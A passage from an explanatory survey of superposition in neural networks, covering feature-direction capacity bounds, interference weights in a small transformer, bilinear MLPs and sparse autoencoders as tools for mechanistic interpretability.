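Suppose that each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on about 0.1% of inputs. The network reads the five neighbouring pairs correctly and misreads the other five, so it makes an error on about 0.05% of inputs. An error this rare adds little to the training loss, so training does little to remove it. But the network always makes the error when features 1 and 3 occur together at full strength. If users later supplied inputs that combined them 20% of the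 time, the error rate would rise from 0.05% to at least 20% without any change in the weights.

Testing the features one at a time would never reveal this failure, but someone who knew the five directions could derive it from the weights with a line of arithmetic, without running the network. Superposition alone therefore does not make a network unpredictable. A language model is hard to predict because nobody has the list of its directions or knows which features will occur together.

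### How many directions fit

Randomly chosen directions are usually much closer to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space than in the plane. In m dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is zero on average and typically about 1/√m in size. The probability that its size exceeds some tolerance ε is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is below N² exp(−mε²/2). This is less than 1 as long as N is below exp(mε²/4), so a set of N nearly perpendicular directions must exist.

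For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, which allows angles within about six degrees of a right angle, the argument guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to nearly 800 million. The number also depends heavily on the tolerance. At 0.05, the argument guarantees only 13 directions in 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones already available.

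Fitting many feature directions into a space is easier than reading several features at once, because small overlaps between directions can add up. In 4,096 dimensions, 50 other features at strength 1, each with a typical overlap of 1/64, could produce a false signal of 0.78 if the overlaps all had the same sign. An attacker can look for inputs that produce such false signals. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to this vulnerability in real networks, and Shi and colleagues still regard the question as open in 2026.

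Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies the same problem of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The number of dimensions needed depends on the method of recovery. If at most k of d features are present, an algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k), given a suitable matrix. A single fixed linear readout needs a number that grows almost as fast as k², according to a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore about doubles the dimensions needed for the search and about quadruples those needed for the linear readout. The lower bound for the linear readout covers the worst case over all allowed inputs, and average errors can be much smaller. Its proof also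 requires that k grow no faster than log d.

A transformer layer lies between the two cases because each neuron applies a linear readout followed by one simple nonlinear function. The survey gives no general bound for such readouts.

A layer can hold exponentially many features if the number present at once stays fixed. If instead each feature is present with a fixed probability p, adding features also raises the average number present at once. Elhage and colleagues show that, under conditions on W and on the accuracy required, the number of features can then grow only in proportion to m/(p ln(1/p)). Leaving aside an unknown constant, that is about 145 features per dimension if each occurs on one input in a thousand, and about 72,000 if each occurs on one in a million. The rarest features take up the least capacity, but a test on ordinary inputs is also least likely to include them.

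### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. Computing the absolute value of one input takes two neurons without superposition, so 100 inputs would need 200. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with only 40 neurons to return the absolute values of 100 inputs. When the inputs were dense, each neuron processed a single input, but when they were sparse, neurons processed several, and the networks approximated more absolute values than they had neurons.

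The researchers traced how this sharing worked in one of the trained networks. One neuron has activation ReLU(2x − ½y), and it adds half its activation to the output for |x| and twice its activation to the output for |y|. If y is −1 and x is zero, the activation is ½, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to |y| but wrongly adds ¼ to |x|. If x is 1 and y is zero, the activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to |x| but wrongly adds 4 to |y|. Another neuron, active when x is positive, then subtracts so much from the output for |y| that the total falls below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The output for |y| can therefore be wrong when x is positive and y is nonzero. Anyone who studied only one of the two neurons would misjudge what the network does.

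Many neurons in these networks had one large weight from a "primary" feature and smaller weights from others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the primary feature, while their weak activations came from a mix of features. A neuron that responds mainly to one feature and has some unexplained weak activity would look the same, so finding many neurons like this in a language model does not rule out superposition.

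Theorists have studied how far this sharing can go, often using the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, proved that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Their construction connects each neuron to a random selection of features and gives it a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its features are present. If there are 1,000 features and each neuron connects to 5% of them, each neuron helps compute the ANDs of 1,225 pairs. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to two features, A and B, gives an estimate of their AND. If A and B are present, all of these neurons return 1. If A and C are present instead, only the roughly 5% that also connect to C become active, so the average is about 0.05.

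If each of d features has its own input and the number of features present at once is fixed, the number of neurons needs to grow only as fast as the eighth power of log d. If the inputs are in superposition, the number needed grows roughly as √d. These growth rates don't give the number of neurons needed for a particular d. For a million features, the eighth power of log₂ d is about 25 billion, more neurons than any layer has. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

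According to the same survey, Adler and Shavit (2024) found a limit that applies to computing features but not to storing them. Their argument concerns a network design that can compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. The same d′ ANDs can be listed in d′! orders, so the weights need about d′ log d′ bits to specify one. A network with a few layers of width m has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a few bits, m² must be at least proportional to d′ log d′, so the number of ANDs can't grow faster than m²/log m. For storage alone, the number of features can grow exponentially with m, provided that few are present at once. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their limit for inputs with at most two features present.

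The bound applies to the family of lists as a whole, so one particular list may need a much smaller network. A trained model has to compute only one particular function, so we can't use the bound to determine how many computations a given language model contains. The bound does suggest that features used in computation take up much more of a network's capacity than features the network only represents.

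It is less clear whether training produces shared computation. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target mixed the inputs slightly, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With an error raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs.

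Whether features share neurons can depend on the loss function and on the task, since features did share neurons in the absolute-value networks trained with squared error. Language models are trained with a different loss on a much more varied task, and these experiments don't show whether their features share neurons. The toy results remain compatible with Linsefors's view that the MLP neurons of language models are mostly free of superposition.

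### Do language models do this?

The evidence that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions is indirect. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the layer's width.

One argument is that models know about too many things for each to have its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, including some of themselves, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. There are probably more such people than neurons. But a model need not have a separate direction for each person. Eight features, four shapes and four colours, can describe sixteen kinds of object, and a model might likewise represent a minor physicist by combining nationality, profession and period. The argument therefore shows that a model would benefit from having more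 features than dimensions, but not that it has them.

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, offer more direct evidence. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that, under a simplified model of how text arises, the vector of a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, with more weight on the more common ones. Shi and colleagues report recovering the sense vectors from real embeddings by looking for sparse combinations. Here several meanings share one vector and can still be separated, although the vectors come from much simpler systems than current language models.

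*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a version of the toy model to study scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as it grows. The model had up to 10,240 features, some common and some rare. The researchers controlled how many features the network kept by adding a term that pushed the feature vectors towards either zero or a length of 1. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss comes from those it leaves out. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. With strong superposition, the network represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink in proportion to 1/m, so the loss does too, for a wide range of frequency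 distributions.

Token frequencies in language have an α close to 1, so widening a model would hardly reduce the loss under weak superposition, while doubling the width would halve the part of the loss that depends on size under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that this part falls as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are much closer to 1, the value expected under strong superposition, than to 0.

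They also measured overlaps directly, treating tokens as the features. They used each model's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. A vocabulary of over fifty thousand tokens must share a few thousand dimensions at most, so overlaps are unavoidable. Their mean square fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This shows that the token vectors are well spread out, but it is weaker evidence than the exponent because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

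The exponent could also match for reasons other than superposition. Liu and colleagues mention a rival model in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation, although they think it applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. Wider models are usually also deeper, and the analysis has to assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that nobody measured the intermediate layers. They would like the theory to predict how loss changes when someone alters the width or the statistics of the features. The case for superposition is therefore strong for the last matrix and weak for the MLP neurons. It is reasonable for the residual stream as a whole, since many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions.

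Mixed neurons are weak evidence that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because a rotation of the features, random initialization or Cammarata's recursive generalization could also produce them. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. The size of a feature dictionary is not evidence for the claim, because researchers choose it before training.

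### Features that are not single directions

All these arguments rely on counting directions, which assumes that each feature has its own direction and varies independently of the others. In real text, features are often related. When Elhage and colleagues made some features of the toy model tend to occur together, the network tended to place them at right angles, where they could not interfere. When there wasn't room for that, it placed them side by side. With still less room, it merged two of them into a single direction that represented their sum, and the difference between them was lost. It tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions.

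On a narrow topic, the features that occur together may be almost perpendicular to each other, so the model seems free of superposition there. An analysis that works on that topic can then fail on inputs that mix topics, where features that seldom occurred together in training overlap.

Some features may not be directions. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites Engels and colleagues, who found concepts that occupy several dimensions in language models, and Gurnee and colleagues, who found quantities laid out along curves. The days of the week show why a network might represent a concept this way. If the days sit on a circle in a plane, each is 360/7, or about 51, degrees from the next. "Three days later" is then a rotation by about 154 degrees, and the same small matrix works for every day, including the step from Saturday to Tuesday. If the days were seven unrelated directions, the network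 would have to learn the result for each day separately.

The seven days of the week form one two-dimensional feature, but someone looking only for directions would find seven and might report heavy superposition. Neighbouring days overlap by 0.62, which would be severe interference between unrelated features. Here the overlap does no harm, because only one day is present at a time, and it carries information, because nearby days have similar vectors. If many features are like this, counting directions exaggerates how many separate things a layer represents.

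A circle of five related values and a pentagon of five unrelated features have the same geometry, so we can't distinguish them from a picture alone, but they respond differently when we change the activation. On the circle, rotating the activation by one step should move the model's answer to the next value, whichever value it started from, and a point halfway between two values should mean something in between. In the pentagon, a point halfway between features 1 and 2 means that both are partly present, and the order of the features doesn't represent a sequence of values.

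Both explanations can be true at once. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features, represented in too few dimensions, form clusters and rings like those reported in language models. Features that occur together then make one another easier to read out, whereas independent features would only interfere. A ring in a language model could therefore reflect both a shortage of dimensions and a useful geometry.

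A network could also store information without using directions. Elhage and colleagues describe storing two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number, t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first digit gives x rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y exactly. They doubt that networks often do this, because later layers would have to unpack t before computing with it, the sharp jumps would be hard to learn, and by their estimate the scheme would need at least 36 neurons to beat linear storage in this example. These reasons are informal, but they explain why most researchers still begin by looking for directions.

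Curved and multi-dimensional features weaken the assumption that features are independent directions more than they weaken the case that features overlap. A model with thousands of circular features, each in its own plane, would run out of perpendicular planes sooner than perpendicular lines. Anyone interpreting the model would still have to deal with interference, now between planes, and would have to find each feature's shape as well as its position. Shi and colleagues say nobody yet knows how common such features are.

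## Why the weights stay hard to read when the features are known

Even if researchers knew every feature in a model and the direction of each one, they would still need to find out how the features affect one another to predict what the model will do. They could calculate this from the weights and the directions by multiplying matrices. But the result would mix the connections the model uses with many others that exist only because so many features share so few dimensions.

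### Virtual weights between features

When a feature s is active, it adds a vector d to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. A feature t in a later layer responds to how far the stream points along another vector, e. The direct effect of s on t is therefore the activation of s multiplied by

V = eᵀd,

which is the virtual weight from s to t. If d is (2, 0, 1) and e is (1, 3, −1), the virtual weight is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so an activation of 4 in s adds 4 to the input of t. To get every virtual weight between two layers at once, one puts the writing vectors into the columns of a matrix D and the reading vectors into the rows of a matrix E, and computes ED. If the signal travels through an attention head, the head's own matrix goes between the two, and the effect also depends on how much attention the head pays to the position where s is active.

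Researchers would like to read virtual weights because a single number would describe the direct effect of s on t in any text. Most transformers complicate this slightly by rescaling the stream before each layer, which multiplies all the direct effects on that layer by the same factor.

### Too few dimensions for the connections

If a model only has to pass on 10,000 features unchanged through a stream of 1,000 dimensions, the virtual weight from each feature to itself should be 1, and the roughly 100 million weights between different features should all be 0. That is impossible, because the matrix of these weights would have rank 10,000, and a product of matrices that meet in 1,000 dimensions has rank at most 1,000.

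If the feature directions are random, the overlaps between them have a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. Most are negligible, but each feature overlaps with 9,999 others, and by chance about 27 of those overlaps will be larger than 0.095 in size. A genuine connection of strength 0.1 would not stand out from these.

Training can choose better directions than random ones, but the total overlap hardly falls. If a matrix has rank at most m and n ones on its diagonal, the squares of its entries add up to at least n²/m. (Its singular values add up to at least n, at most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal.) In this example the minimum is 100,000. The useful weights contribute 10,000, so the others contribute at least 90,000 and their typical size is at least 0.03. The five features in a plane from the previous section reach the minimum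 exactly. Of their 25 virtual weights, five are useful and the other 20 are either 0.309 or −0.809.

Training can arrange features so that the large overlaps are between ones that seldom occur together, such as knitting and Icelandic law. Someone reading the weights will therefore tend to find strong connections between the features that have least to do with each other.

### Two definitions of interference

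Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition and call the by-products interference weights. They ask readers to treat the claims in this informal note with low confidence. They return to the toy model of superposition and treat WᵀW as a matrix of virtual weights for a very simple circuit, in which each feature should connect only to itself.

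Interference can be defined in two ways. The first compares the actual virtual weights with ideal ones, roughly those that training would produce if it could set each virtual weight separately, and counts the difference as interference. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 0.5. Under the first definition, 0.3 of it is interference. Under the second, the whole weight probably counts as real, because removing it would probably raise the loss.

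The five features in a plane show how the loss test works and why its result depends on the data. The weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is −0.809. When both features are present at full strength, removing this weight raises the readout for feature 3 from 0 to 0.691, closer to the correct value of 1. Removing it changes nothing on other inputs with one or two features, so the weight is harmful. The weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.309. Removing it makes the readout for feature 2 worse by 0.309 when features 1 and 2 occur together, and better by the same amount when features 1 and 3 occur together. This weight is irrelevant if the two pairs are equally common, and helpful if features 1 and 2 are the more common pair.

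Olah and colleagues trained two small networks on the same task, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. Comparing two networks would therefore be a way to tell real weights from interference weights, but for a large model it would mean training a second one and matching its features to those of the first.

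Interference weights are hard to filter out because they are not always smaller than real ones. Olah and colleagues saw this in a language model, where a feature for Base64 text had real and apparently spurious weights of similar size. They then reproduced the overlap in a toy network that squeezes 128 features with sparse random connections through 16 dimensions, where no threshold on size can separate the two kinds of weight.

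Both definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. Current feature dictionaries have tens of millions of entries, and even ten million features form 10¹⁴ pairs. One definition requires optimising the weights for all those pairs, and the other requires measuring the loss with each weight removed in turn. Treating the network's actual weights as a sum of separate contributions does not always recover the real weights between features either. For example, two features might both need doubling and share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, and no part of it belongs to either feature alone.

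### A small model with 331 million connections

The toy networks did not show whether interference weights matter in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer small enough to check. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. Its training data was roughly 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The researchers left out the rescaling step, so every path through the model is an exact product of matrices.

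In place of the 1,024 MLP neurons, they used 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce what the MLP layer computes. The other units need no dictionary. The model reads 4,096 possible tokens at 1,024 possible positions, which makes 5,120 inputs, and it gives a score to each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next. Six families of virtual weights connect these units:

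| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Score of the next token | 5,120 × 4,096, about 21 million |
| Token or position | Transcoder feature | 5,120 × 4,096, about 21 million |
| Transcoder feature | Score of the next token | 4,096 × 4,096, about 17 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Score of the next token | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096, about 84 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Transcoder feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096, about 84 million |
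| Token or position | Token or position that a head attends to | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120, about 105 million |

The total is 331,350,016, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original if the transcoder's error is added back.

The word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token. The direct path from the current token and its position scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly high.

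The direct weight from "IN" to "utions" is larger than the weight from "IN" to any other next token, including plausible endings such as "E". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature cannot explain it. This is the clearest evidence so far that weight superposition creates misleading connections in a trained language model.

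### Measuring what a weight does

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output, whether good or bad. They estimate how far the probabilities of the next token would move if the weight were absent, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the KL divergence. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, the estimate is

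effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activation at the source, pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j, and E is the average over a large body of text. A large weight can have very little effect if its target is never plausible. For example, with s equal to 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.026, about 13,000 times as much.

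For each weight that leads to a transcoder feature, the researchers recompute the feature's activation without that weight. This lets them find weights that keep a feature inactive.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it harms them. For weights that lead directly to a token's score, it equals

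helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(j is the next token)],

where the last factor is 1 when token j really does come next and 0 otherwise. For the weight from "IN" to "utions" that factor is always 0. Since w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so the weight is bound to be harmful.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped to about a thousandth of the top score. "T" came first, "E" second, and the next few were also capital letters that could plausibly follow "IN". Sorting by size is much less informative for this token, partly because the sizes vary less. The median weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the highest.

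Sorting by effectiveness didn't always separate the helpful weights from the harmful ones. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moved these weights down the list, though some of the most harmful weights stayed near the top among the helpful ones.

A group of weights can also mislead even when each weight in it has a real effect. For example, one feature is strongly active only on line breaks in code, particularly in repeated blocks of declarations. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, so the feature appears to track how far the text has got. But position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest weights therefore don't reveal how the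 feature singles out line breaks, which depends on negative weights from other kinds of blank space. Input from attention indicates that the surrounding text is code, both at line breaks and at other blanks, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other blanks.

### How many weights can one remove?

Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 0.01 nats means this probability typically falls by about 1%, for instance from 10% to 9.9%.

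Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.011, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070. The full trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens, so the model keeps nearly 99% of that advantage even with 85% of its weights removed. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse.

The result is less helpful for reading the model than it sounds, because the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, hurt performance badly.

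A better measure might allow more pruning, so they also estimated how many weights are helpful. Measuring this for every weight would take too much computation, even in this model, so they used a random sample of 7,765 weights and a billion tokens of text. On average, 47.6% of the sampled weights were helpful, and 12.7% had no effect at all. The 47.6% figure is weak evidence by itself, because about 44% would be helpful if each weight that had an effect were equally likely to help or hurt. But the share is still in the tens of percent when it includes only weights whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero. By that estimate, a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful connections.

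Most of them help very little, however. About 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Applied to the whole model, these shares amount to about 8 million and 45 million weights. Eight million is less than three times the parameter count, and a description of that size might be useful if every connection in it made sense. The estimate is rough because 2.4% of the sample is only about 190 weights. It also assumes that the effects of removing weights one at a time can be added up, but removing many together may do more or less damage than that sum.

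In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and the strongest helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range. This is what one would expect, because training quickly corrects a weight that causes serious damage but does little to correct one whose effect barely reaches the output.

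### Reading the weights takes data as well

Neither measure can be computed from the weights alone. In the formula for effectiveness, w comes from the network, but s and pⱼ depend on the text. Turner and colleagues averaged them over about 537 million tokens, and they needed more text to find the sign of a weight's helpfulness, because most weights help on some tokens and harm on others. Their results therefore reflect both the weights and the statistics of the training data.

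Once somebody has discarded the ineffective and harmful weights, the remaining ones describe how the model behaves on text like the text used for scoring. But the discarded weights are still in the model and can affect its behavior on other text. If a user sets a word puzzle that joins capital letters to lower-case endings, "utions" becomes a plausible continuation of "IN". The discarded weight between them would then have a noticeable effect, and a forecast from the remaining weights would miss it. Researchers could score the weights again on such puzzles, but they would first have to anticipate that users might set them.

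Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably mostly ignore interference weights, since they don't help the model, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They also mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Leaving out interference weights is reasonable for studying what a model has learned to do, but riskier for predicting what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.

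### Larger models

The evidence from large models is much thinner. Researchers at Anthropic found that many virtual weights in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they connect were never active together. They suspected interference but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, had no further evidence for it. An unused weight might serve a purpose on rarer text. A strong negative weight might even look unused because it always keeps its target feature switched off.

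The researchers' remedy was to reweight each connection by how the two features behave together. One version multiplies the virtual weight from s to t by

E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features. If the features are never active together, the result is zero, however large the weight. If s typically has an activation of 5 when t is active, a modest weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5. This removes many connections that make no sense, but the ranking can then depend more on which features occur together than on the weights. It also gives no credit to a connection that successfully suppresses its target.

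Turner and colleagues regard such reweighting as a substitute for effectiveness that takes less computation, and they found that the two give similar results in their small model. Their measures don't scale well to the largest models. Effectiveness is manageable to compute for weights that lead straight to the output, but most weights in a deep model lead from one hidden feature to another. Anthropic's researchers began studying single prompts largely to avoid interference, because only a small share of the features is active on any one prompt and the rest can't interfere.

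### Would other units give fewer weights?

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring the weights would make their model much sparser. They think the problem is the units, and suspect that the same model would need fewer connections if it were described using different ones. Suppose that 1,000 tokens end words, another 1,000 begin them, and the model has learned to expect a beginning after an ending. Connecting the individual tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,000 links between tokens and features, and a single weight between the two features.

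This explanation fits the finding that so many weights each help the model slightly. The transcoder could also be improved, since several of its features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. But nobody has yet found the better units, even for a model with one layer, so the explanation is still a conjecture. If it is correct, one should be able to remove the vast majority of weights without harming the model, once the weights are expressed in the right units. Some interference would remain even then, because the new features would still have to share 256 dimensions.

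### Where researchers have read the weights

Researchers have had most success with weights when they already knew what at least one end of a connection meant and the path between the ends was short. For example, one transcoder feature in the small model of Turner and colleagues responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights point to the East Asian full stop and to the fragments that begin the codes for Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would have been right about this feature but wrong about "IN", and could not have used the sizes of the weights to tell which reading was correct.

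Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights and a single sample of text to find neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the kind of text surrounding a token. The sample was needed because the weights alone don't determine how much an attention head attends to each token. The head computes a score for each token, takes its exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all the tokens so far, which depends on the whole text. But some heads spread their attention widely and take little account of content, so their sum averages over many tokens and varies only moderately between ordinary texts. Gibson measured this sum on the sample for six such heads and treated it as a constant. Gibson could then compute from the weights how much each word in the surrounding text raises or lowers a given neuron's activation.

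One of the neurons distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. Words and fragments such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise its activation, and "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson had identified this response before observing it. "Isis" is also among the 50 tokens that raise its activation most. This may reflect what British newspapers wrote about, or it may be interference, and we can't tell which from the list.

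Gibson then compared the approximation with the actual contribution of the six heads on 1,000 texts from the web. The median correlation over the neurons was 0.95, with about 14% of the variance unexplained. The errors occur where one would expect. For example, the Bible has an unusual density of common words such as "the" and "of", which changes the sum, so the method consistently underestimates the input to a neuron for religious writing on that text. The method therefore predicts successfully from weights, with a known error and a partly known range of validity. But it predicts a neuron's input, not the model's output, and first-layer neurons are a favourable case because only attention lies between them and the tokens. The method also relies on the way GPT-2 represents position, and Gibson considers models with rotary position encoding, a common alternative, significantly harder to analyse.

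A different approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, left the nonlinear function out of the gated MLP layer, so that each neuron computes just a product,

(wᵀx)(vᵀx).

The output of such a layer in any direction is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write as xᵀQx, with a symmetric matrix Q that comes from the weights alone. Linear algebra provides an exact way of splitting it up:

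xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢᵀx)²,

where the qᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, which are at right angles to one another, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Each term depends on a single pattern in the input, and the terms simply add up. For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ splits into ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The output rises when the two inputs agree and falls when they differ. No comparable exact formula exists for a layer with ReLU or SiLU, where the contribution of one input depends on whether the others have opened the gate.

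Pearce and colleagues applied this to a network that recognises handwritten digits. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and the main patterns picked out the horizontal stroke at the top and the curve at the bottom. Keeping just a few patterns for each digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01%. They also used the patterns to construct images that fool the network, which tests their interpretation of the weights on inputs outside the data.

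Pearce and colleagues also took on a public challenge to work out the secret rule that a network used to label images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture. Earlier contestants had needed the dataset and a hint to find it. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its weights contained one dominant pattern, which computes almost exactly that similarity. However, the method does not work on the challenge's original network, because that network isn't bilinear.

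Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers reach the same loss as those with the usual gated layers for the same training time, and a marginally higher loss for the same amount of data. But language models are harder to interpret than the image models they studied, where the inputs were pixels and the outputs were ten digits, so the meaning of both was obvious. In a small language model, the researchers found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not", but they had to take the input and output features from dictionaries. Those features still share a narrow residual stream. Because bilinear layers leave out the nonlinear function, it is possible to calculate exactly how any two features interact, but this doesn't show which of these interactions the model uses.

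## What feature dictionaries recover and what they miss

Nobody has a list of a large model's features, but researchers can try to estimate one from the model's activations. If only a few features are present on any one input, each activation vector is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually look for this dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the model's activations.

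### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᵀh + bᵢ).

Researchers often call these entries latents, which helps to distinguish them from the features that the model itself represents. The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the vector from the latents that are active:

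ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active at once. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty with λ. Some newer designs, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of latents active.

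The toy model's five features in a plane show why the penalty matters. The vector for feature 1 equals 1 × d₁ and also 1.618 × (d₂ + d₅), because d₂ and d₅ lie on either side of d₁. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active latent.

In the last step, a language model usually labels the features, much as GPT-4 labelled neurons. The dictionary's training loss does not depend on these labels or on how the network later uses h.

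A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but its encoder reads the input of an MLP layer and its decoder has to reproduce the layer's output. It therefore replaces a computation instead of redescribing a vector. The virtual weight between latents in two transcoders is the same for every text, but it describes the model only as far as the transcoders match the layers they replace. Shi and colleagues report conflicting evidence on how well transcoders perform. The paper that introduced them for language models found them at least as good as SAEs, while a Google DeepMind team found them worse in all six layers it compared.

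### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents closely. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The latents were easier to describe than the neurons, with separate ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The researchers wanted a latent's description to hold on varied data, including inputs written to test it, and to fit the latent's effect on later layers. They expected a good dictionary to let researchers change a network's behaviour in predictable ways.

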